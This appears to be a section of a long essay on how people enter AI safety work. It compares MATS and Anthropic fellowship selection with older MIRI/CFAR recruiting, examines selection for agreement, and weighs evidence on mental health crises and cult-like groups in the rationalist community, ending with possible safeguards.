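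In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the organisers published internal messages explaining their reasons. They wrote that much alignment research looked suspiciously like research that makes AI more capable, and that people worried about AI had contributed a good deal to its progress. They also wrote that many people in the field had found it hard to think clearly in the current social environment. In one message they complained that a large share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject "seem legit". A commenter disagreed, saying that most of the field was just trying to make progress and that most of the others were open about doing something else.

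Another reader could not see how the offices had made some of these problems worse. A subsidised office helps its users do more of whatever they already do. Closing it makes sense if that work is harmful or confused, but would not make anyone think more clearly.

These were the organisers' impressions, and they had not surveyed the people who used the offices. But they were insiders who had come to share outside critics' concern that a crowded social scene was bad for people's judgement. Their worry about speeding up AI applies at least as much to the newer fellowships, which send many of their graduates to AI companies.

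### Two fellowships in 2026

MATS accepts applications from anyone aged 18 or over and does not require experience in AI safety. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks under a mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cohort that ran from 28 September to 4 December, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and safety non-profits such as Redwood Research.

MATS admitted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model first screened out about one applicant in ten for clearly falling short. Language models then graded the rest against a rubric, and 804 advanced to mentor review. Mentors invited many of them to interviews or work tests, and ranked 189 they would like to take.

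Rejected applicants may reapply, and about a quarter of the summer applicants had applied before. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because returning applicants were more likely to pass the early stages. The field still attracts far more people than it can take, although these applicants could apply from home and had more employers to try than MIRI's candidates did.

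Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started its own fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and the fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and develop it with a mentor. According to Anthropic, applicants do not need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

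| | MIRI and CFAR, 2010s | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Reading LessWrong, meeting staff, attending a workshop | Application form and 20-minute reasoning test | Application form |
| Evidence of skill | Work on MIRI's problems in front of its staff | Coding and research tests, interviews, work tests | Ability to carry out research |
| Who chooses | The future employer | Central scoring, then individual mentors | The company that may later hire them |
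| Length | Days at a workshop, then trial work | 10 to 12 weeks, often followed by 6 to 12 months more | Four months |
| Place | Bay Area | Berkeley or London | Berkeley or London |
| Support | Travel and board, and later some stipends | $19,200, housing and food | $3,850 a week in the United States |
| Afterwards | Sometimes a job at MIRI | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field | Over 35% have joined Anthropic |

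The main difference is that MIRI's recruits usually met the staff first, whereas applicants to MATS's main research track take tests first and meet mentors near the end. Those who reach that stage can apply to as many mentors as they like, so one mentor's dislike does not end their candidacy. MATS lists forms, tests, references and interviews among its selection methods, but nothing like the circling that CFAR held with MIRI's recruiter present.

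Anthropic's fellowship is closer to MIRI's trial work, because the company can watch people for four months before deciding whether to hire them. But fellows usually aim to publish a paper, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. A fellow Anthropic turns down can show that work to another employer, which would have been difficult after a trial on one of MIRI's private projects.

### What the tests measure

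MATS scores applicants to its largest track, which covers experimental research on AI systems, by weighting research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the tests identified people whom mentors wanted, but different groups of mentors wanted quite different things.

The formula also favours people who are already close to the field. MATS multiplies the research part of the score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how well an applicant's experience matches the projects they chose. This rewards applicants for relevant experience regardless of their beliefs, but it makes entry harder for able outsiders.

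Nobody yet knows how well such measures pick out good researchers. In the three cohorts that MATS (2026) examined, a standard coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of those admitted. This does not prove that coding skill is irrelevant, because most of those admitted had done well on the test, which makes any relation harder to detect. But everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings in these cohorts. The ratings were also crude, since mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to rate them highly on everything.

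Some mentors still prefer to judge applicants by watching them work. Fourteen trainees of Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection, had failed MATS's central screen for summer 2026, and eight of them ended up ranked, mostly through his process. MIRI had hired in much the same way. The method is attractive because a mentor who has watched someone do research knows things that a form can't capture. But it also favours anyone who has already won a mentor's attention. Nanda's opinion of his own trainees is not independent evidence that the central screen was wrong.

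MATS also measures something close to belief. To learn whether people are working on AI safety for the right reasons, it asks applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scores them from 0 to 100 on how well their order matches a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on this measure and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth.

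This is the most direct evidence that some selection for agreement survived the change of method. Karnofsky gave no figures for his charge against MIRI in 2012, but the programme has published its own. The link between agreement and being ranked is weaker than a fourfold gap suggests. In a randomly chosen pair of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not, the ranked applicant has the higher agreement score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 40 of the 189 people ranked came from the two-fifths of applicants with the lowest agreement scores.

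Knowledge may also explain part of the gap, because someone who has studied AI safety is more likely to know the expected order and to have relevant skills. The analyst who prepared these figures called the question an easy and effective screen and recommended keeping it. That is reasonable if the question filters out people with no interest in the subject, but it may also filter out people who know the subject well and think the reference ranking is wrong.

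Some rationalists make the opposite complaint, that MATS takes too many capable engineers who do not care deeply about existential risk. MATS's staff reply that mentors increasingly want research ability above all, which the staff consider an improvement. One mentor thought most projects at a recent cohort's poster session were shallow, and blamed career incentives to produce quick, recognisable results. MIRI's recruits had more freedom to think for months without producing anything, which made its approach attractive but also hard for outsiders to judge.

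### Housing, mentors and money

Much of the old setting remains. MATS gives its fellows housing and offices, and most of them choose Berkeley over London. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, a notice for the summer 2025 cohort, listed connecting fellows with the Bay Area's alignment researchers among the programme's aims. Fellows also spend weekends and holidays together. For a few months their home, work and friends may all come from one organisation, as they did for many people at Leverage. But fellows know on arrival when the arrangement will end, and they can ask to take part from elsewhere.

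The mentor still has considerable power. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to *Applying to MATS*, selection for the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and on a review in which fellow and reviewer are anonymous to each other. The review limits the damage a hostile mentor can do, but a fellow may still need that mentor's reference. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

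Most MATS fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. These fellows have two people to turn to, both of whom work with them on research. Leverage's critics described trainers who acted as both manager and therapist.

MATS fellows can make a complaint through a form that all staff can read, one that only the two executive directors can read, or one that goes only to the board. The board form matters most because it lets fellows complain about the people in charge. All three forms go to people with an interest in MATS's reputation, so a fellow might reasonably want the option of complaining to an outsider as well. Anthropic gives its fellows access to benefits, which vary by country, much as an ordinary employer would. These arrangements are sensible, but only a count of fellows who came to harm could show how well they work.

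The donors have changed less than the admissions process. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a close-knit group of donors aligned with effective altruism funds many training programmes, including MATS and ARENA, another course for alignment researchers. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. Anthropic's fellowship does not need such donors, but its fellows depend on the company instead, because they work on questions that fit its research priorities.

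### How people now enter the field

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey describes the older route into the field, in which personal contact mattered most and LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fiction also drew people in. According to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), the respondents were only some of the people doing, or interested in, work prioritised by longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. The survey mostly recorded success stories and would have missed people whom the community had put off completely.

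MATS's records for summer 2026 are newer and cover a much larger group, but they show who vouched for applicants, not what first interested them in AI safety. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts applicants by where their referees worked. Each applicant could name two referees, so the groups overlap.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants with such a referee | Share ranked by a mentor |
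|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% |

Applicants with a referee inside the field had much better odds of being ranked by mentors, who ranked only 7.2% of those without one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the people they ranked, 140 out of 189, had no such referee. Taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, made almost no difference. A reference from one insider may help an applicant more than a long record of attendance, which would fit the importance of personal contact in 2020. But people who work at safety organisations may also be better prepared, so the reference itself may not explain their success.

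It is harder to tell how many of these applicants came through LessWrong or effective altruism. Only 11% had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but this is a poor estimate of the community's influence and probably too low, because a doctoral student whose referee is a machine-learning professor may have started with Yudkowsky's essays. The community clearly had a large influence on established researchers. Transformer reports that many of the most prominent ones credit Yudkowsky's writing with helping to bring them into the field.

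People who arrive in mid-career may find entry harder than students do. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had spent an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law and policy. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A sample this small can't represent everyone who tries, and the unusual subject may explain part of the difficulty. But the interviewees could compare the move with earlier career changes, and student fellowships do little for people with mortgages and established careers.

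### Does the field still reproduce one outlook?

A field that recruits from new places can still teach everyone to think alike. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions.

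In their account, these activities reinforce each other. A student joins a university group, reads the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and takes a job at an AI company, where they still read research on the same forums. As more members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it.

Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had accepted money from the FTX Future Fund as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's connection to effective altruism, and had met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Ahmed wants people in the field to disclose such connections, as researchers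 funded by the tobacco industry have to.

Ahmed's argument explains how a field could keep one outlook while its recruits change. But a study of forums and prizes can show how an outlook spreads without showing how many people adopt it. The people who liked the community but doubted its ideas are evidence for both sides, because friendship kept them close to it, as she would expect, but had not made them agree with it.

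People usually reply that the field has outgrown the rationalist community, because machine-learning academics and companies now supply most newcomers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had thought alignment "very fringe".

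MATS's figures on applicants mostly support this reply. Three times as many applicants had a referee in academic machine learning as had one at an AI safety organisation, and among those whom mentors ranked, the numbers were 87 and 49. The evidence is weaker for companies, since only 324 applicants had a referee in the AI industry, but companies are more important as employers. *Apply to MATS 9.0* counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various institutes and non-profits, out of more than 450 people MATS had trained.

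The selectors look more like the community Ahmed describes. MATS had room for about 80 fellows in its winter 2024–25 cohort, but 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223. According to *MATS mentor selection*, MATS wanted to choose among these mentors using expert opinions from a range of perspectives within the field of AI existential safety. That allows for disagreement about methods, but gives little say to a scientist who thinks existential risk is the wrong problem. The chosen mentors then select the fellows, and a small group of donors pays for much of the programme.

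The companies are not clearly outsiders either. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this movement and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of it. Torres added that many of the companies' employees do not share the movement's vision, and some do not know of the connection. A newcomer from an AI company might therefore share the movement's outlook or have a quite different one.

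Research on AI safety still has weak links to some neighbouring fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to philosophers such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and compares it with research on AI ethics, which often studies harms AI already causes. About 83% of the co-authorship in the two literatures is within one field or the other. Researchers in AI ethics also keep to themselves. According to Transformer, researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, often reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic conferences and journals.

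One remedy would be to make results easier to check, without changing friendships or hiring. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document their work, so that outsiders can challenge a close-knit group's claims. Fellows who publish papers already do some of this, and much more than MIRI did with the research it kept private from 2017.

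MATS could also test whether selecting for agreement helps. It has compared coding scores with mentors' later ratings, and could do the same with the risk-ranking scores of its summer 2026 fellows. If those who agreed most with the reference ranking did no better work, the risk-ranking question may be screening out good researchers. If they did better, conviction may be a real qualification, as MIRI's defenders believed. But the mentors share much of the outlook being selected for, so a fair test would need reviewers from outside the field to judge the fellows' research without knowing their scores.

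## What the cases share and where they differ

People in most of these groups believed that their work might decide humanity's future. The groups differed much more in who controlled members' housing, who could question their work and what they would lose by leaving. The table compares MIRI, CFAR, Leverage 1.0 and the Zizians with the fellowships of the 2020s. Many entries come from former members' accounts, some of which the organisations or their staff dispute.

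| | MIRI | CFAR | Leverage 1.0 | Zizians | Newer fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared housing | Early visiting fellows | During workshops | Perhaps half the members | Several associates on one property | Offered by MATS for a fixed term |
| Boss acting as therapist | Debugging by senior people in the same circle | At least three staff | Common in the psychology teams, though Leverage says nobody had to accept it | No formal bosses | Mentors and managers work on research |
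| Secrecy | Strong from 2017 | Weak | Strong, even between teams | Members cut off old friends | Weak, since most fellows hope to publish |
| Belief in unique importance | Strong, by Taylor's account | Present | Strong | Strong | Weaker, since many employers do the work |
| Drug use | Some individuals, including Taylor | Disputed | Not prominent in the accounts | Not prominent, though some tried sleep experiments | None reported |
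| Outside measures of success | Few once research became private | Participants' reports | Few in psychology, more in business projects | None | Papers, reviews and later jobs |
| Ability to leave | Other jobs available, but friends in the same circle | Much the same | Hard, since job, home and friends went together | Hardly any known former members | Fixed end date, but the mentor's reference matters |
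| Reported harm | Taylor's breakdown, whose cause people dispute | Damage from debugging, which Salamon acknowledges | Lasting distress in several members | Six deaths, with no trial yet | No published count |

Five cases can't show which of the first seven features led to the harm in the last row. Leverage and the Zizians differ from the rest in several ways at once, and people have looked much harder at the groups where something went wrong. But the table is evidence against some simple explanations. MIRI, CFAR and Leverage shared a belief in unique importance, so that belief can't be the whole reason Leverage's psychology teams fared so much worse than CFAR's staff. Shared housing is also a poor explanation, because some shared houses helped their residents a lot.

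### Ten interviews from inside the community

Benton House was one of those. In 2025, Brennan compared it with more troubled groups after interviewing ten people connected with Leverage, the Zizians, Black Lotus and others. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, led by Brent Dill, that took part of its philosophy from a role-playing game about magic.

Brennan asked people to describe an ordinary day. Members of the troubled groups remembered talking about psychology and about one another. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that a person meant to let their comrades down. People from Benton House remembered playing estimation games, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

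One Benton House resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. He would lie in bed in the morning and tell himself that the whole future depended on him getting up and learning to program, so he got up. He thinks nobody could live like that forever, but it helped him at the time. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

Brennan concludes that groups stayed healthier when they had goals in the outside world, such as writing software or publishing papers, and got into trouble when they became absorbed in their own psychology. Programmers find out quickly when a program doesn't run, but people who spend five hours discussing a small quarrel have no similar check and can come to see it as both profoundly important and impossible to solve.

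Leverage's teams can also be compared with each other, since they shared a founder and a way of recruiting. The team that built a cryptocurrency was among the healthier ones, while colleagues already saw the teams that did ten-hour debugging sessions as more like cults. CFAR worked on psychology too, but it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. If long exposure to this kind of work is harmful, CFAR's staff should have suffered less than Leverage's, and by most accounts they did.

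Brennan's article relies on ten people's memories of several groups, so Brennan heard from only a few members of each. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of their inner life speculative. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. The interviewees may have been franker with a friend than with a reporter, but they were not a random sample. The article also quotes Jessica Taylor, so it is not fully independent of her own account.

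Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people in a group that is already falling apart will spend more time discussing their feelings about one another. Leverage rarely dismissed anyone and moved people who fitted badly from team to team, so some teams may have ended up with more unhappy members. MIRI doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since it had an outside goal and published theorems. But its researchers could work for years without learning whether their approach would make AI safer, so they got much weaker feedback than a programmer does.

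Based on the interviews, Brennan advises individuals to be somewhat cautious of a group whose members mostly discuss psychology and their own relationships, and more cautious if the conversations are tense, last for hours and crowd out the rest of life. Brennan recommends having several circles of friends, ideally including some who aren't rationalists, and keeping work, housing and therapy separate. Brennan also suggests that people check surprising beliefs with someone they didn't meet through the group, and be especially suspicious of long, abstract arguments that hurting people is acceptable or that only one thing matters. In Brennan's view, anyone with nowhere else to go should think hard before joining a high-demand group.

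Brennan asks the wider community to stay in touch with people whose group is going wrong, without attacking the group or making them defend it. Leverage's members got tired of having to justify their employer at parties, so they went to fewer and lost contact with people who might have noticed they were in trouble. Brennan also wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", meaning things a person should refuse to do even when an argument for them seems very good.

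### Were crises unusually common?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen in every large population, but people talk about them more when the culprits have a strange philosophy. To test this for psychosis, one needs to know how many new cases to expect among people of the same age.

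Simon, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Presentation of First-Episode Psychosis in a Population-Based Sample*, searched the records of five American health systems with about eight million members. After checking a sample of patients' notes, they estimated 86 new cases of psychosis a year for every 100,000 people aged 15 to 29, and 46 for those aged 30 to 59. These figures include people whose symptoms involved drugs. Most patients first saw a doctor outside hospital. In the younger group, 23 of the 86 were first diagnosed in a hospital or emergency department.

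European figures are lower. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* (Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues, 2017) covered parts of five European countries and Brazil. It found 61 cases a year per 100,000 men aged 18 to 24 and 27 per 100,000 women of that age, with a tenfold difference between the highest and lowest places. It excluded brief psychoses caused by intoxication. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled many studies and found a rate of 26.6 for adults in general. Rates can differ even between similar sets of records. In *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, the rate for men between about 21 and 40 was 96 in one set of primary-care records and 51 in another.

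A rate of 50 cases per 100,000 people per year is therefore a reasonable middle figure for a community of mostly young adults. At that rate, the expected number of cases among 300 people over three years is 300 × 3 × 50 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.5.

| New cases per 100,000 people a year | What the rate describes | Expected among 300 people in three years | Expected among 3,000 people in three years |
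|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Americans aged 15–29 first diagnosed in hospital or emergency care | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | Middle figure for young adults | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 86 | Americans aged 15–29 diagnosed anywhere | 0.8 | 7.7 |

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor counted herself and at least three others who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. If all four were first psychoses in a circle of 300 people, the probability of four or more cases by chance would be less than 1 in 800 at the middle rate. In a circle of 3,000, it would be about two in three. Whether the four cases are a striking cluster or roughly the expected number therefore depends on how many people are counted as part of the circle.

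Taylor wrote of the "immediate" social circle of MIRI and CFAR, which sounds more like 300 people than 3,000. But she did not say that all three of the others were having their first psychotic episode. People also go to psychiatric hospitals for severe depression or when an earlier illness returns. *A mental health resource for EA community*, a guide for effective altruists, cites estimates that 2.6% of American adults have bipolar disorder in a given year and 1.1% have schizophrenia. Among 300 typical adults, about eight would have bipolar disorder and three would have schizophrenia. A few of them could easily need hospital care within three years, even if no one else became ill.

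The calculation also assumes that someone chose the group and the years before looking at the cases, but people noticed the illnesses first and argued about the boundary afterwards. The rate will be high inside any boundary drawn around a known cluster.

Employees are a better group to count because their employer has a list of them. Taylor knew of two former MIRI employees besides herself who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021. If 100 people had worked at MIRI by then, about 0.25 new cases would be expected among them in five years at the middle rate, so three cases, including Taylor's, would be twelve times the expected number. This is the most worrying comparison in the record, but it depends on one person's knowledge of her colleagues' health and on a guess about how many people had worked there.

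The wider community looks much less unusual. A LessWrong commenter later listed every full-blown manic or psychotic episode they could easily recall in the Bay Area community. There were 11, most of which had led to a hospital stay. The list covered about ten years and, by the commenter's estimate, a community of several thousand people. In that time, 3,000 people would have about 15 new psychoses at the middle rate and about 7 at the hospital rate. The list was surely incomplete, but even several more cases would not show a clear excess. At least five of the 11 people had taken a psychedelic or cannabis shortly before, and at least three had not.

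Anna Salamon said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after one. If "soon after" means within a month, that period covers 150 person-years in total, and the middle rate predicts fewer than 0.1 new cases, far below the two she knew of. But one of the two people had taken cannabis brought by another participant, and both may have had milder episodes before. Salamon also knew of a third person who became ill after CFAR had accepted them but before they attended. People who sign up for a CFAR workshop may already be at higher risk, and an intense week away from home may add to it. CFAR now advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not come, or should at least ask their psychiatrist first.

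Gossip can make the community as a whole seem worse than it is. A university department with 100 doctoral students would have, on average, about one new case of psychosis every 20 years, so most students would finish without hearing of any. A connected community of 3,000 would have one or two every year, and its members would hear about nearly all of them. They would report far more psychosis than their friends at universities, even if the rates were identical.

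Crises were probably more common than chance would predict among the people closest to MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. There is no good evidence that they were more common among Bay Area rationalists as a whole.

### Doctoral students and startup staff

Psychosis is rare, so it might be more sensible to compare ordinary anxiety and depression. Doctoral students resemble MIRI's recruits in many ways. They are clever young people on low pay, working on uncertain projects under a supervisor who has a lot of power over their careers.

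Doctoral students do poorly on mental health surveys, but these surveys may overstate the problem. In *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students*, 40.6% of 1,265 students at a university in Barcelona scored above the cut-off for anxiety and 46.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. Keloharju, Knupfer and colleagues (2024) warn in *PhD studies hurt mental health but less than previously feared* that surveys tend to exaggerate mental illness and often lack a proper comparison group. People who are struggling may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about mental health.

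Swedish records avoid this problem. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) tracked prescriptions for psychiatric medication among the country's doctoral students. Before the doctorate, they used such medication about as often as similar people with master's degrees. Their use rose after they started, and by the fifth year it was 40% higher than before they began. It then fell, at about the time a typical student finishes. Doctoral students still used less medication than comparable members of the general population.

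The timing suggests that the doctorate itself was hard on people, because they had not been unusually ill when they arrived. Lund University's *PhD studies may trigger mental health problems* explains that a survey taken at one moment can't show this, because a high rate of illness among students could mean either that studying harms them or that people with earlier problems are more likely to choose a doctorate.

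The same uncertainty affects every claim about rationalists' mental health, because nobody has followed a group of recruits from before they joined until after they left. If such a study found a 40% increase in psychiatric prescriptions, that would be bad, but no worse than the increase among Swedish doctoral students. Prescriptions measure fairly common troubles, though, and would reveal little about terror of demons or pressure to accept debugging from a manager.

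The evidence on startup staff is much thinner. Taylor says that people often call startups cults, "with good reason", and that San Francisco's startup culture regularly produces cult-like groups and the associated symptoms. She gives no figures. If she is right, AI safety organisations may have picked up some of their bad habits from the startups around them, and the harm would be less specific to rationalists.

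### Six explanations

Many of the people who were harmed were vulnerable before they joined. Brennan found that most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions. Some were mentally ill, some had survived abuse, and some could barely pay for a place to sleep. Transgender people were especially likely to belong, partly because many had lost their families' support. But Blume was vulnerable too, and Benton House helped him, so vulnerability doesn't explain why a group is bad, though it helps explain who suffers in one.

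It also includes circumstances that an employer can change. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows people from many dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very good or very bad experiences. She thinks one major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

Black Lotus is the best case for blaming particular individuals. One member told Brennan that when Dill wasn't there, the camp gave him experiences he still cherishes. By Brennan's account, when a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector, who would then believe that everyone was on Dill's side. Leverage is the best case against blaming individuals. Its former members described trainers who broke people down in six-hour sessions and then lay awake with panic attacks from sessions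 they had undergone themselves. Even Vassar's critics disagree about how much he caused.

The main evidence for blaming amateur psychological work is that Leverage's psychology teams, which did the most of it, suffered the most, while CFAR did less and suffered less. Brennan also describes how one technique, belief reporting, can mislead people. A person resolves to tell the truth and then says aloud what they "really" believe. Someone annoyed with a partner might hear themselves say that they don't love them, think they have discovered the truth and end the relationship. Salamon has heard from people who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops that these occasionally set off mania or psychosis too. If so, the danger lies in intense psychological work in general, which rationalists took up enthusiastically without much training.

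Extreme stakes gave people a reason to put up with things they would otherwise have refused. Dill persuaded some of his followers that he was a genius who would do great things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to cure him seemed worthwhile. One of Brennan's interviewees said that high stakes make small things seem very big, and big things seem about the same size as small ones. A row about the dishes can then feel as serious as a confrontation with the police. Yet Blume also believed the future depended on him, and he responded just by learning to program. Thousands of people now work on a danger they consider enormous, and there is no sign that most of them are in crisis.

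Isolation made mistakes harder to correct. Leverage took care of many members' meals, transport and even post, and helped them through breakdowns that its own sessions had brought on. Much of this was kind, but some people were helpless when they left. Leverage's teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams could not see what was happening in the others. People who are becoming ill or adopting frightening beliefs often withdraw from their friends, so isolation can also be a symptom. But at Leverage, the shared building and the secrecy rules came years before the fear of demons.

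Finally, the community attracted people who take ideas seriously, in the sense that they act on everything a belief implies once they accept it. Brennan's interviewees mostly insisted that beliefs were central to the trouble, although many academics regard a cult's beliefs as secondary to its methods of control. Brennan's main example is Maximilian Snyder, who has pleaded not guilty to murdering Curtis Lind and seems to have known Ziz mostly through her blog. No court has yet established whether he killed Lind or why, but if he did it because of Ziz's ideas, nobody had to isolate or threaten him first.

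Taylor told Brennan that rationalists distrust society's experts and work things out for themselves, but that some of them aren't clever enough to do it well. Other rationalists, she said, "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." The same independence helped rationalists recognise the dangers of COVID-19 and AI early, so the community can't simply train people out of it.

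These explanations account for different things. Isolation and amateur psychology best explain why Leverage went worse than CFAR. Vulnerability helps explain why two colleagues on the same team could have opposite experiences. High stakes and a willingness to act on ideas explain why intelligent people stayed after the warning signs appeared, but both were too widespread to explain why one group failed and another did well. Particular individuals mattered a great deal in Black Lotus and probably much less elsewhere.

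### Is there a common cause of selection for agreement and harm?

Taylor's remark that people who put up little resistance were more likely to get hired suggests that the two complaints about recruitment are directly connected. Such people will tend to agree with their employer and will also find it hard to refuse a debugging session, a secrecy rule or an 80-hour week.

Insularity could also produce both problems without anyone intending them. An organisation that can't measure its success from outside still has to decide whom to hire and trust, and shared beliefs are an easy criterion. A member who feels that something is wrong also lacks an outside check, because everyone they might ask already shares the organisation's assumptions.

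The cases fit this theory only partly. Leverage hired people with strongly opposed politics and still did more harm than MIRI or CFAR, because its members depended on the same trainers, landlord and founder whatever their politics. MATS's risk-ranking question selects for agreement to some degree. Nobody knows how many MATS fellows come to harm, but there is no obvious reason why the question would harm them. Selection for agreement and exploitation can therefore each occur without the other.

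A lack of outside checks is the most plausible common cause. If so, a group would make fewer hiring mistakes and do less harm when outsiders judged its research and its members could take their problems elsewhere. Hiring a few sceptics would not necessarily protect anyone, because a sceptic who lives in the boss's building would find it as hard as other members to take a problem outside the group.

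### What the safeguards would cost

Each explanation supports a different precaution, and all of them have costs.

| If the main cause is | A suitable safeguard is | The main cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior vulnerability | Warning people about intense events and helping them to keep savings, a doctor and a way home | Some people stay away who would have been fine |
| Particular individuals | An independent person who investigates complaints and can exclude someone | Investigations take time, and a mistaken ban can wreck a reputation |
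| Amateur psychological work | No therapy by managers, short voluntary sessions and professional help for anything deeper | Fewer experiments, and the loss of methods some people value |
| Extreme stakes | Limits on working hours and firm rules against harming people for the cause | Slower work on a problem that may be urgent |
| Isolation | Separate employers and landlords, and fewer secrets | Higher rents for staff, and a greater risk that dangerous findings spread |
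| Taking ideas seriously | Asking a knowledgeable outsider before acting on a drastic conclusion | Delay, and the loss of some strange ideas that are true |

Screening out applicants with a psychiatric history would be one of the worst precautions, though it looks like the easiest. If 2.6% of CFAR's 1,800 participants had bipolar disorder, the same rate as among American adults in general, that would be about 47 people. If both known episodes happened to people in that group, a ban would have prevented two crises but also turned away 45 people who came to no known harm. It would also have given everyone with a history a reason to hide it, leaving the staff less prepared when someone became ill. A clear warning takes little effort and leaves the decision to the applicant, who knows most about the risk.

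Separating management from therapy is the strongest candidate for a first reform. It would have helped at least three CFAR staff whose jobs involved debugging that Salamon later felt uncomfortable about, and it would have removed one of the worst features of Leverage. It makes sense whether the problem was vulnerable staff, a domineering manager or the techniques themselves. Organisations would lose some convenience, since a colleague understands the work and a therapist may not. But staff who like debugging could still do it with a friend who has no say over their pay.

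Separate housing costs more. Leverage's shared building seemed a sensible way to save money, and Benton House shows that living together can help people who have little else. A group that can't afford separate housing could still give residents a lease that outlasts the job, so that nobody has to find a new job and a new home at the same time.

Secrecy is the hardest to reform because some AI research may be dangerous to publish. Researchers still need someone to talk to when the work becomes frightening. An organisation could pay for a therapist who is bound by professional confidentiality, has no other connection with the community and reports nothing to the employer. The therapist could recognise, without knowing the technical details, that a patient had stopped sleeping or had begun to believe that their thoughts could destroy the world. But the therapist could not tell a researcher whether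 the secrecy was justified, which Taylor also questioned. For that, the organisation would need an outside expert whom it trusted with the secret and who was free to say that it wasn't worth keeping.
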